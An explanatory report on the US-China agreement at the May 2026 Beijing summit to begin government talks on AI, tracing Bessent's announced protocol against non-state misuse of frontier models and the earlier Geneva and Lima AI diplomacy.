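# The US–China government dialogue on AI agreed at the May 2026 Beijing summit

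## What happened in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026?

At a summit in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026, US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would begin talks on artificial intelligence (AI). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the plan on 14 May in an interview with the business channel CNBC, and a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry confirmed it on 19 May. Neither government published an agreed text on AI. The summit also ended without a joint statement, as AsiaNews noted in *Trump and Xi in Beijing* (2026), so the evidence for what the leaders agreed about AI comes from separate statements by US and Chinese officials.

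The promised dialogue is Track 1, the diplomatic term for talks between governments. Bessent's meeting with the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in South Korea on 13 May, to prepare the economic side of the summit, was also Track 1 because both men could negotiate on behalf of their governments. Track 2 means unofficial talks between scholars and former officials, such as a workshop where American and Chinese computer scientists compare ways of testing AI models. Participants in Track 2 talks can speak more freely, but they cannot make commitments for their governments.

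### From the arrival to the Chinese confirmation

The trip was the first by a US president to China since Trump's visit in 2017. He and Xi had last met in October 2025 in Busan, South Korea, where they agreed on a one-year truce in their trade war. Trump had planned to come to Beijing in early April 2026 but postponed the visit because of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February with American and Israeli attacks.

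He landed on the evening of Wednesday 13 May. The officials on the trip included Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, whom China had sanctioned over his conduct as a senator, and Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, who negotiates trade agreements for the president. Business leaders came too, including Elon Musk of Tesla and Tim Cook of Apple. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, was a late addition and boarded the president's aircraft at a refuelling stop in Alaska.

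On Thursday 14 May Xi received Trump at the Great Hall of the People with a military band and a 21-gun salute, and the two delegations talked until about noon. The American side included Rubio, Greer and Bessent. In *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs named He Lifeng, the foreign minister Wang Yi and the senior party official Cai Qi on the Chinese side. It also said that Trump had asked each of the executives travelling with him to introduce themselves to Xi. The two presidents then toured the Temple of Heaven. Xi gave a banquet that evening, where Trump invited him to the White House for 24 September.

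The AI talks became public that same Thursday, on the sidelines of the summit. Bessent said in his interview that the two countries would set up a "protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors, as CNBC reported in *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). A non-state actor is a person or group that does not act for a government, such as a criminal gang that locks a hospital's computers for ransom.

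After the talks, each government published its own summary of the meeting, called a readout, and the two were very different. Semafor found that only the White House mentioned Chinese investment in the United States, the Strait of Hormuz and Iran's nuclear programme, and that Beijing included a stark warning over Taiwan, while the White House wrote nothing about Taiwan. The Chinese readout does record, in one line, an exchange of views on the Middle East. Neither readout explicitly mentions AI or any other technology issue, as CSIS, a Washington research institute, observed in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

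Friday's programme was more private. Xi walked Trump through the gardens of Zhongnanhai, the compound where China's leaders live and work, then hosted him for tea and a working lunch. Trump told reporters that the two had made "fantastic trade deals" but gave no details, according to the German broadcaster DW's running log, *Trump departs Beijing after whirlwind China visit* (Oelofse, Rahn and colleagues, 2026). He left for Washington the same day. The Chinese readout of the meeting, *President Xi Jinping Holds a Private Meeting* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), does not mention AI either.

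On Friday 15 May, a Japanese television reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, whether the presidents' talks had produced anything on AI. Guo replied with a general sentence about developing AI for the good of all, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 15, 2026* (2026). Shortly before midnight the ministry released a much longer account, *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026). Wang said that the presidents had spent nearly nine hours together. He answered seven questions but did not mention AI, even when he listed the fields in which the two countries would have more exchanges: foreign policy, military relations, the economy and trade, public health, agriculture, tourism, contacts between ordinary people, and law enforcement.

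On Saturday 16 May, China's Ministry of Commerce listed five results of the trade talks in *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Preliminary Outcomes*. It described them as preliminary and said details were still under negotiation. The White House published its own list on Sunday 17 May. It was only on Tuesday 19 May, four days after Trump left, that Guo told a reporter from Chinese state television that the two heads of state had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs recorded his statement in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026* (2026).

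### What else was on the table

Most of what the two governments put in writing concerned trade. The Busan trade truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026. NPR reported in *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) that neither side had confirmed an extension, although China said that continuing the truce would benefit everyone. The presidents created two standing bodies. The Board of Trade is to manage trade in goods that neither government considers sensitive, and the Board of Investment is to discuss investment issues. China also announced that the two sides would discuss matching tariff cuts on products worth $30 billion or more.

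According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), China approved an initial order of 200 Boeing aircraft, its first commitment to buy American-made Boeing planes since 2017. It also promised to buy at least $17 billion of American farm products a year through 2028, on top of the soybeans it had already agreed to buy, and renewed the expired listings of more than 400 American beef plants. China's Ministry of Commerce confirmed an arrangement on aircraft without giving a number, and coupled it with an American guarantee to supply engines and parts. *The Xi-Trump Summit* (Huld, 2026), which compares the two accounts for the business publication China Briefing, notes that the ministry did not confirm the $17 billion either.

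The two governments' accounts differ more on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics and whose supply China dominates. The White House wrote that China would address American concerns about shortages of these and other critical minerals, naming yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. China's list of five outcomes from 16 May does not include the subject. When reporters raised it on 20 May, the Commerce Ministry answered that it was still reviewing export permit applications that met its rules and was willing to work with the United States on stable supply chains.

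Of the summit's two main security issues, the US government emphasised Iran and the Chinese government Taiwan. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on the last day that about a fifth of the world's oil had passed through the Strait of Hormuz before the war, and that the strait had been effectively closed since. The White House said both leaders wanted the strait open, opposed any tolls on ships and agreed that Iran must not have a nuclear weapon. Its readout of 14 May, which TRT World quoted at length, also mentioned the chemicals that traffickers use to make fentanyl. Xi called Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries and warned that mishandling it could lead to conflict. China regards the self-governing island as part of its territory. Rubio told an American broadcaster during the visit that US policy on Taiwan had not changed.

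The Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, published a summary, *Trump Wraps China Visit* (2026), at the end of the visit. The summary treated AI as one of four main subjects, alongside trade, Iran and Taiwan, but its only evidence for an agreement on AI was Bessent's remark to CNBC.

The fact sheet of 17 May is the fullest American list of what the summit achieved, and AI is not on it. The document's purpose may explain part of the omission, since its title refers to results for "American Workers, Farmers, and Industry", but the White House had room to include AI among the other diplomatic items. The list begins with several of these: a relationship of "strategic stability", Iran, the Strait of Hormuz, North Korea, and mutual support for the two international summits that the countries were to host later in the year. The White House also gave a whole section to the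 new boards of trade and investment, which are channels between the two governments, much as the AI dialogue was meant to be.

Still, the omission of AI from the White House fact sheet is weak evidence about what the presidents said to each other, since the fact sheet also omits Taiwan, which they certainly discussed. It does show that three days after Bessent's announcement, the White House did not count the AI talks among the results it chose to advertise. Readers can compare the American and Chinese lists to see where they differ on aircraft or beef. Neither list has an entry on AI, so anyone trying to establish the terms has to compare a television interview with a spokesman's answer.

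### Where the two AI industries stood

The United States and China had the two strongest AI industries in the world in 2026. The American one was ahead, with the year's most capable models coming from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Bessent told CNBC that the Chinese were "substantially behind us" but had "a very advanced AI industry" (The Star, *Bessent to CNBC*, 2026). He was speaking for one of the two competitors and did not say how large the gap was.

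A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so a model loses that status as newer ones surpass it. The frontier model on officials' minds in May was Anthropic's Mythos, which had exposed major security weaknesses in software, as the Reuters reporter David Lawder wrote on the day of Bessent's interview. Its reputed skill at cyberattacks had alarmed officials in Washington and elsewhere, and Anthropic had said it would at first release the model only to selected business partners. Bessent expected the next models from Google and OpenAI to be much more capable.

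Anthropic keeps Mythos on computers it controls, and customers send requests to the model. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter the model. DeepSeek, a company in the Chinese city of Hangzhou, did this with its R1 model in January 2025. The best open-weight models of 2026 were Chinese, though they were some months behind the American frontier. The American lead was therefore largest in models that their developers could still withhold, while much of China's best work was available to anyone in any country.

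Computing hardware was the other source of American advantage. Training and running large models takes many specialised chips, and Nvidia, Huang's company, designs the best known of them. The US government limits China's access through export controls, which require sellers to get a government licence before shipping certain goods abroad. Nvidia needed US permission to sell Chinese firms the H200, a chip less advanced than its best, and had delivered none under the latest approvals by the time of the summit.

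Meanwhile, China was working to reduce its need for such permission. Heidi Crebo-Rediker, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought this partly explained why the truce suited both governments. In her view, it gave China time to consolidate its technological independence, and gave the United States and its partners a short time to make their own industries less vulnerable to pressure. On that reading, the two presidents agreed to talk about AI during a pause that each side meant to use to strengthen its position against the other.

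## What had the two governments said to each other about AI before?

The American and Chinese governments had held only one formal meeting on AI before the Beijing summit. It took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, following an agreement between Xi and Trump's predecessor, Joe Biden. Between that meeting and the summit, Biden and Xi agreed on a sentence about human control of nuclear weapons, Xi mentioned AI to Trump at one meeting, and scholars and former officials from both countries kept meeting unofficially.

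### Woodside, November 2023

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at Filoli, a country house in Woodside, California. AI was a small item at the meeting, which mainly restored broken contacts. The leaders welcomed the return of high-level talks between their militaries and set up a working group on illegal drugs such as fentanyl. Biden brought several cabinet members, including Secretary of State Antony Blinken, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, according to the South China Morning Post's *Joe Biden, Xi Jinping, in first meeting in a year*. Xi's party included his chief of staff, Cai Qi.

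The only sentence on AI in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) says the leaders affirmed that their governments should hold talks to address the risks of advanced AI systems and make AI safer. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported the agreement to establish talks in *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) but gave no purpose for them. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington research institute, called the result modest and found the Chinese statement vaguer than the American one, since it only listed AI among fields for cooperation, next to counter-narcotics. This difference between the American focus on risk and safety and the more general Chinese description remained when officials met in Geneva six months later.

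### Geneva, May 2024

Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the American delegation. Chhabra was responsible for technology at the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, and Center was the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Officials from the White House, the State Department and the Department of Commerce, which administers export controls, joined them. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. It included officials from a wider range of agencies: the Ministry of Science and Technology, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the internet regulator, the economic planning commission and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

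Washington set modest public aims for the Geneva talks. "We're focused on how both sides define risk and safety here", a senior Biden official told reporters, including The Washington Post. Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* reported that no concrete results were expected. A US official also complained, according to the South China Morning Post (2024), that Beijing was rapidly deploying AI in civilian, military and national security fields, often in ways that Washington thought harmful to its own security and that of its allies.

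China's own readout is the clearest account of its priorities. Yang's department published it on its WeChat blog, and Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reproduced it in English. The Chinese officials wanted the United Nations to take the leading role in governing AI, with a framework and standards that most countries would accept. They also protested against American "restrictions and pressure" on AI, the most important of which were the export controls on advanced chips that the US government had introduced in October 2022.

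The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) does not mention the Chinese protest. It records that the United States raised concerns over the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China), which the Chinese account leaves out. Both governments called the discussion constructive, but their accounts otherwise overlap little. The Americans affirmed the need to keep lines of communication open, and the Chinese wrote that both sides would continue to carry out what their leaders had agreed near San Francisco. Neither account contains an agreed measure or a date for another meeting.

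Americans who have looked back on Geneva tend to blame the preparation and the choice of delegates. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, called the meeting "shambolic" in Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026). He said diplomats had not done the groundwork, so each side arrived with its own idea of the agenda and of what the meeting would achieve. According to Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted to get export controls lifted. Rush Doshi, who worked on the talks for the Biden administration, thought Beijing had limited them by sending its foreign ministry instead of a technical agency, according to The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*.

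The attendance lists support this only in part. A diplomat led the Chinese delegation, but three of the agencies with him dealt with science, industry or the internet, and the two American leaders were security and foreign policy officials. The lists name agencies but few individuals, so they don't show how much technical knowledge the delegations had. The Chinese readout supports Singer's other point, that Beijing treated chip restrictions as part of the subject. Washington did not want to bargain over them. Singer writes that a "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States would ease export controls in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety, was rejected in 2024.

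### Lima, November 2024

Biden met Xi for the last time as president on 16 November 2024 in Lima, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Trump had won the US election eleven days earlier. Cai Qi and the foreign minister, Wang Yi, attended with Xi, and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, briefed reporters.

In Lima the two leaders agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) contain nearly identical sentences on this commitment. The two earlier Geneva readouts had no matching sentence.

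Sullivan explained the statement's importance in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), saying that the two countries had never made one like it. He worried that, in the longer term, two nuclear powers with strong AI industries might be unable to agree on anything in either field, though he did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. A reporter reminded him that China had recently declined to sign a text with a similar principle from a conference in Seoul, and asked whether Beijing had changed its position. Sullivan answered that the two sides had not had this agreement at Woodside and now did. Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler write in *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), a commentary from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, that reaching the agreement took "a year of grinding diplomacy".

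Neither government defined human control or offered the other a way to verify it. Neither version of the sentence mentions AI, although Xinhua's English report, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), added the words "instead of AI". A government could presumably keep the commitment and still let AI detect an incoming attack or recommend a response, so long as a person made the final decision. Eighteen months later, Stokes and Remler were still urging Trump to have experts work out what the commitment meant in practice.

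Biden and Xi also agreed on more general language. Both governments noted with approval that they had co-sponsored each other's resolutions on AI at the UN General Assembly. According to the American readout, the leaders also affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and to develop military AI prudently. The main Chinese readout omits these two points. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), a longer account by the ministry's spokesperson released a few hours later, includes them, so Beijing had accepted both points but gave them less prominence.

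It is hard to say how much the Geneva meeting contributed to any of this. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, credits the meeting with producing the nuclear agreement. But neither Geneva readout mentions nuclear weapons, and Sullivan presented the sentence as a step in both nuclear risk reduction and AI safety. Diplomats working on nuclear policy may have done as much for it as the AI delegations. Concordia AI's other observation is better supported: the two governments had not formally discussed AI risks since.

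### Why no second round followed

When a reporter in Lima asked whether Trump would carry out the agreement on AI, Sullivan said he had received no assurances. *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, says that the two sides had scheduled a second round of talks, but that it did not go ahead after Trump returned to the White House.

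That explains 2025 better than 2024, because the Biden administration had not held another round in the eight months between Geneva and Trump taking office. The dispute over chips is probably part of the reason. A week after Geneva, RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, listed China's protest against American restrictions among the things that could derail later rounds, because nobody could fully separate AI from the rest of the relationship. Biden's officials wanted to discuss the dangers of AI but not chips. As long as China's delegates wanted to discuss both, a second meeting would have run into the same difficulty as the first.

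Trump and Xi then met in Busan on 30 October 2025 for about an hour and forty minutes, and talked mostly about trade. Bessent and Rubio were in the American delegation, and Cai Qi, Wang Yi and He Lifeng were in the Chinese one. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (2025) reports that Xi brought up AI as one of five promising fields for cooperation, along with illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases, and asked the responsible departments to strengthen their exchanges. The ministry's summary of Trump's remarks does not mention AI, and neither does its list of the fields in which the two presidents agreed to cooperate more ("economic, trade, energy and other fields").

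The Fudan scholars write that both sides expressed a commitment to cooperate on AI at Busan, but the ministry's own text attributes the idea to Xi alone. Stokes and Remler report that the leaders did not discuss AI in depth and that no further talks came of it. In July 2026, Quartz (2026) described the talks planned for September as the first official AI dialogue under Trump.

### The unofficial talks

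Track 2 talks went on throughout. The best known series began in October 2019, when Brookings and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing first brought together American and Chinese specialists on AI and national security. The two teams met regularly in neutral countries, with funding from two private foundations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024). The Americans chose people with government experience, such as Colin Kahl, who had been the Pentagon's head of policy under Biden before he led the US delegation.

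David Edelman, a member of the American team and a former official, told Hass that such meetings are useful because officials rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion or a fifty-page study of each detail. Outsiders do have time, and they can try out ideas that governments are free to adopt or disown. Hass added that progress over the seven years had been uneven, with sudden advances after meetings that seemed to achieve nothing. Both men have an interest in the reputation of the series, but they claim only limited benefits for it.

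MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that the unofficial Brookings–Tsinghua meetings helped lay the groundwork for the official talks in Geneva. They also write that Geneva focused on military uses of AI, but neither government's readout supports this. Still, the official and unofficial talks covered related subjects. An earlier collection of essays by members of the Brookings and Tsinghua teams, which opens with Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, dealt with military AI, the subject of the one specific sentence on AI that Biden and Xi agreed on.

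A later collection, from 2026, took up the subject that Bessent would announce in Beijing. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, made three proposals to the two governments:

- They could agree on common safety guidelines for AI models, so that a criminal whom one country's models refuse cannot simply switch to the other's.
- They could share information about people who have tried to misuse AI, including examples of what they asked for.
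- They could set up an emergency line, for instance in case a group attacks one country and makes the attack look as if it came from the other.

Qi Haotian, a Chinese member of the dialogue, broadly agreed in his reply, provided that cooperation started small, stuck to clearly defined high-risk uses and avoided broad limits on the spread of AI. He argued that such limits would hurt poorer countries. Bessent's "protocol" closely resembles Chan's first proposal. That does not prove that Bessent's staff had read the essays, and by then Anthropic's Mythos had given officials a pressing reason of their own to worry about non-state actors.

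Chinese participants in other unofficial settings were also asking for official talks to resume. Concordia AI reports that Zhao Hai, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called for reviving Track 1 (government-to-government) talks on AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. The following month, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation against catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who met Chinese party advisers and heads of AI laboratories, wrote in Townhall that they all made the same complaints in the same order, beginning with export controls, and then asked to move the conversation from competition to managed risk.

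### The weeks before Beijing

After Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, banks and governments hurried to strengthen their defences. China did not have early access, Laurie Chen reported for Reuters, so its companies worried that they would face attacks using such models without having one for defence. The model gave both governments a concrete reason to talk that they had not had in 2024.

In Washington, the main advocate of talks on AI was Bessent, who was organising the summit for the United States. He confirmed in advance that AI was on the agenda, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Trump had a different emphasis, saying on 4 May that he would remind Xi that the United States was leading in AI (Renshaw, 2026, *Trump calls Xi meeting important trip, says US leads in AI*). Outside the administration, Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the two presidents to consider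 "AI redlines" and limits on uncontrollable superintelligent systems. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, was more concerned with holding China accountable for copying American models.

On 6 May the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were weighing official talks on AI. Bessent was leading the American side, and Beijing had yet to name his counterpart, according to Reuters' summary, *US, China weigh launch of official discussions on AI, WSJ reports* (2026). The Decoder's summary adds that China had so far involved Liao Min, a vice minister of finance. The governments were considering regular meetings on three risks: AI models that behave unexpectedly, autonomous weapons, and attacks by non-state actors using open-source tools. They were also discussing a hotline.

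A Reuters journalist asked China's Foreign Ministry the next day who would lead the talks for China. The spokesman, Lin Jian, said that the two countries were in communication about Trump's visit and that he had "no information to offer at the moment" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on May 7, 2026*, 2026). He gave almost the same answer on 8 May when a Japanese broadcaster asked about the main topics of the summit in general (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on May 8, 2026*, 2026). The Fudan scholars therefore read too much into his restraint about the AI talks when they took it as a sign that AI was a key item in the preparations.

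Beijing seems to have been more forthcoming in private. A source who knew of China's approaches told Chen that Beijing had itself suggested a formal mechanism for AI talks, led by Bessent and Liao. American officials were more tentative when they previewed the trip on 10 May. *Trump and China's Xi set for talks spanning Iran, nuclear, trade and AI* (Hunnicutt and Bose, 2026) reports that they wanted "a channel of communication" on AI to avoid conflicts over the use of advanced models, but that its form was "yet to be determined". On the day Trump landed, two US officials told Chen that substantive commitments on AI were unlikely.

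### What was different in May 2026

The two governments had published matching words on only one specific subject, human control over nuclear weapons. They had no common text on non-state actors, the subject Bessent put at the centre of the new talks. Neither government's readouts from Woodside, Geneva, Lima or Busan mention the misuse of AI by criminals or terrorists, and none contains an agreement on testing frontier models or on chips. Almost all the preparatory work on non-state actors had been done in Track 2 dialogues.

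Diplomats and technology officials had run the Geneva meeting, whereas finance and trade officials prepared the 2026 talks. The Fudan scholars saw a practical advantage in this change because the trade teams already met often through a stable channel. They also expected the change to pull the AI talks towards export controls, the issue that had divided the delegations in Geneva. Chen found that expectations were also low because neither Bessent's department nor Liao's specialises in AI.

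Two other changes were more favourable. Biden and Xi had agreed on their sentence on nuclear weapons two months before Biden left office, while Trump and Xi already planned to meet again in Washington in September. Hass took the expectations they raised in Beijing as a sign that they wanted some progress to show by then. Singer argued that China had begun to take extreme risks more seriously. He pointed to the Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute that had developed its own tests for such risks and got results that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called similar to his company's.

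China's public language had changed much less. When the Foreign Ministry confirmed the dialogue on 19 May, it spoke of promoting AI development and improving AI governance for the good of humanity, according to Xinhua's *China, US agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Its officials had said much the same in Geneva. As in 2023, only Washington had named a risk for the talks to address.

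## What did Scott Bessent announce?

Bessent announced the AI talks, and the "protocol" to keep powerful models from non-state actors, in a few sentences of a long television interview that was mostly about trade, oil and inflation. He was answering a question from CNBC's Joe Kernen about how the United States should handle AI, not about China. Kernen had mentioned Anthropic's rise, its troubles with the US government and the danger of hackers using Mythos.

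The transcript that CNBC (2026) released is the fullest record of the interview. Kernen interviewed Bessent on the afternoon of 14 May, Beijing time, after Trump and Xi's morning talks, and the channel broadcast the recording on its breakfast programme in New York. The presenters interrupted the recording just before the answer on AI to show Trump speaking live, then returned to it. After that answer, Kernen asked nothing more about the talks with China and did not ask Bessent to explain what a protocol was. He moved on to the government's dispute with Anthropic and then to Taiwan.

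### The claims one by one

Bessent said that "the two A.I. superpowers are going to start talking". He also used the future tense for the protocol, but a few minutes later spoke of "fulsome discussions" with the Chinese as if they had already begun. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) also reported that the delegations were discussing AI at the summit. Officials had probably talked about AI in Beijing and planned to begin regular talks later.

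The talks were to cover "the A.I. guardrails", a loose term for limits or safety measures. Bessent did not list any. His most specific statement was that the protocol would deal with best practices, which in business usually means methods that leading firms use and others can copy. He gave no examples in May, but for AI these might include testing a new model's hacking skills before release or checking who a company's customers are. By November, his description of the dialogue included sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

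Bessent said the aim was to keep non-state actors from getting hold of "these models". He had just described the products of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so he seems to have meant the most powerful American models. A protocol like this could help protect both countries from criminals and terrorists, but it would not limit what either country's armed forces or spies did with AI against the other. Bessent did not mention autonomous weapons, which the Wall Street Journal had listed as a possible subject a week earlier.

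When Bessent said he did not want to "stifle innovation", he was talking about American companies, not setting a condition for the talks with China. He said the government's job was to get the most innovation together with the highest level of safety, and that everything the companies had done so far was voluntary. This matters for the protocol because, if American developers cooperated only by choice, Bessent could hardly promise China that they would follow a common rule. His government had not settled its own policy either. A week after the interview, the White House again delayed an executive order on AI, as Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) reported in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*.

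Finally, Bessent said that the United States would put its own best practices and "U.S. values" into AI and "then roll those out to the world". This is hard to reconcile with a protocol that two governments write together. He may have been reassuring American viewers, or he may have expected China to adopt American rules, which Chinese specialists were unlikely to welcome. On the day of the interview, Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University, wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

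### The argument from the American lead

Bessent told CNBC that the United States could have these discussions "because we are in the lead". He said he did not think the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were that far ahead.

Bessent's argument has two premises, that the United States has a large lead in AI and that this lead makes the talks possible. In May he left the second premise vague, because he did not say which government would refuse to talk if the positions were reversed. He was clearer at the Economic Club of New York on 23 June, when he said that the Chinese were willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead, "so we have to stay ahead" (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

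Some evidence supports this. The country that is behind has more to learn from talks about advanced models, and Chinese companies without access to Mythos had reason to worry about attacks. Laurie Chen's source had also told Reuters that Beijing suggested a formal mechanism for talks. But the United States was ahead in 2024 too, and no second round followed the Geneva meeting, so a lead is not enough on its own. A lead may not be necessary either, because if both countries had equally capable models, both would still have reason to fear criminals getting hold of them, and there would be more such models to protect.

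If Bessent is right, though, China's interest in talking would fade as its developers caught up, and the talks would be weakest just when both countries had very dangerous models. The United States would also have a reason to keep the export controls that China protested in Geneva, because they are meant to hold back Chinese AI. It would have to be careful about what it shared, since a detailed account of how an American company tests and protects its models might help a Chinese competitor.

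In the June speech, Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" of AI, and Seth reported that he ranked that risk above concerns about safety or jobs. A government with those priorities can still negotiate over safety, but it would presumably abandon the talks if they threatened its lead.

### The Paris interview of 19 May

Bessent gave his first interview since the summit to Reuters on 19 May, during a meeting of G7 finance leaders in Paris. He named the arrangements with China on trade, investment and AI as the summit's most important achievements. He also expected officials to start consulting each other on AI guardrails within four to eight weeks, between mid-June and mid-July. China did not confirm this timetable at the time, and Quartz reported in July that the two governments still had to decide who would attend, where they would meet and what they would discuss.

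Bessent ranked AI much higher than the White House had two days earlier, when it left AI off its official list of results and called the two new boards the "cornerstone" of the agreement. He had a personal stake in the AI talks because he was leading the American side.

Bessent may have meant little more by "protocol" than an agreed way of handling a subject. Lawder paraphrases this part of the Paris interview and applies the word to all three arrangements, two of which, on trade and investment, were standing boards where officials would meet. In diplomacy, a protocol can also be a binding treaty, such as the Montreal Protocol of 1987 on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

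| What Bessent said about | CNBC, 14 May | Lawder, 19 May |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | "The two A.I. superpowers" | US and Chinese officials |
| Start | No date | Within four to eight weeks |
| Models covered | "These models", after naming Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Powerful models such as Mythos, and tools from DeepSeek |
| The protocol | Best practices to keep models from non-state actors | A matter for later negotiations |
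| Legal force | Nothing | Nothing |

The mention of DeepSeek made the task much bigger, because anyone could already download its models. It was still largely unclear who would take part, since Bessent named no Chinese counterpart in either interview.

### No signed agreement

Bessent said on 14 May that the two countries were "going to" set up a protocol, and five days later he still expected to discuss it in further negotiations. Neither government published a text, and descriptions of the Beijing result as a signed AI pact are wrong. When China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the outcome on the day of the Paris interview, it described a dialogue between the two governments, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) does not mention a protocol.

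CNBC, which broadcast the interview, may have caused some of the confusion. The first sentence of its article uses the word "unveil" for the two countries' protocol, although the headline describes them only as planning one. Bessent probably added to the confusion by talking of "achievements", which made a plan sound like a result. No official is known to have referred to a signed document. The governments could in principle have signed one and kept it secret, but Bessent was keen to promote the talks and would have had good reason to mention it.

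### Why the Treasury led

A finance ministry is an unusual choice to lead talks on AI, but Bessent's interest in the subject came largely from banks. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that he sought a bigger role in AI policy early in 2026, after financial institutions warned that advanced models could leave critical infrastructure open to attack. The systems at risk included those that banks use to send each other money through the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. By the time of the summit, the Treasury was working with the 11 largest banks on their weaknesses. It had begun to do the same with large regional banks and planned to share what it learned with smaller ones.

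He also became one of the administration's contacts with Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that on 17 April he joined a meeting between the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The government was fighting Anthropic in court at the time because the Pentagon had declared the company a risk to its supply chain. In the Beijing interview, Bessent declined to speak for the Pentagon but said Anthropic had been "very engaged" with the White House and the Treasury.

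Bessent had room to take on more. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had left earlier in the year. Wiles did not normally handle AI day to day, but she was receptive to Bessent's worries about Mythos and the financial sector, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). One Axios source said the private sector trusted Bessent as "a sober actor". Cai and colleagues found that he had taken an "outsize role" in drafting the delayed executive order, and that this had caused friction with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom Bessent considered too slow.

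Bessent was also already running economic relations with China. He told CNBC that he had met He Lifeng eight or nine times and had a very good working relationship with him. In his June speech he called himself "one of the point people" on AI policy and "the point person" on the economic relationship with China. The talks involved both jobs, which explains how he was in a position to lead them, but there is no public account of why Trump chose him.

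Bessent's role may also have mattered for the Chinese side. China's finance ministry has little direct involvement in AI policy, but Sheehan suggests in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that it may keep a coordinating role because it was involved early in the preparations and is the US Treasury's counterpart.

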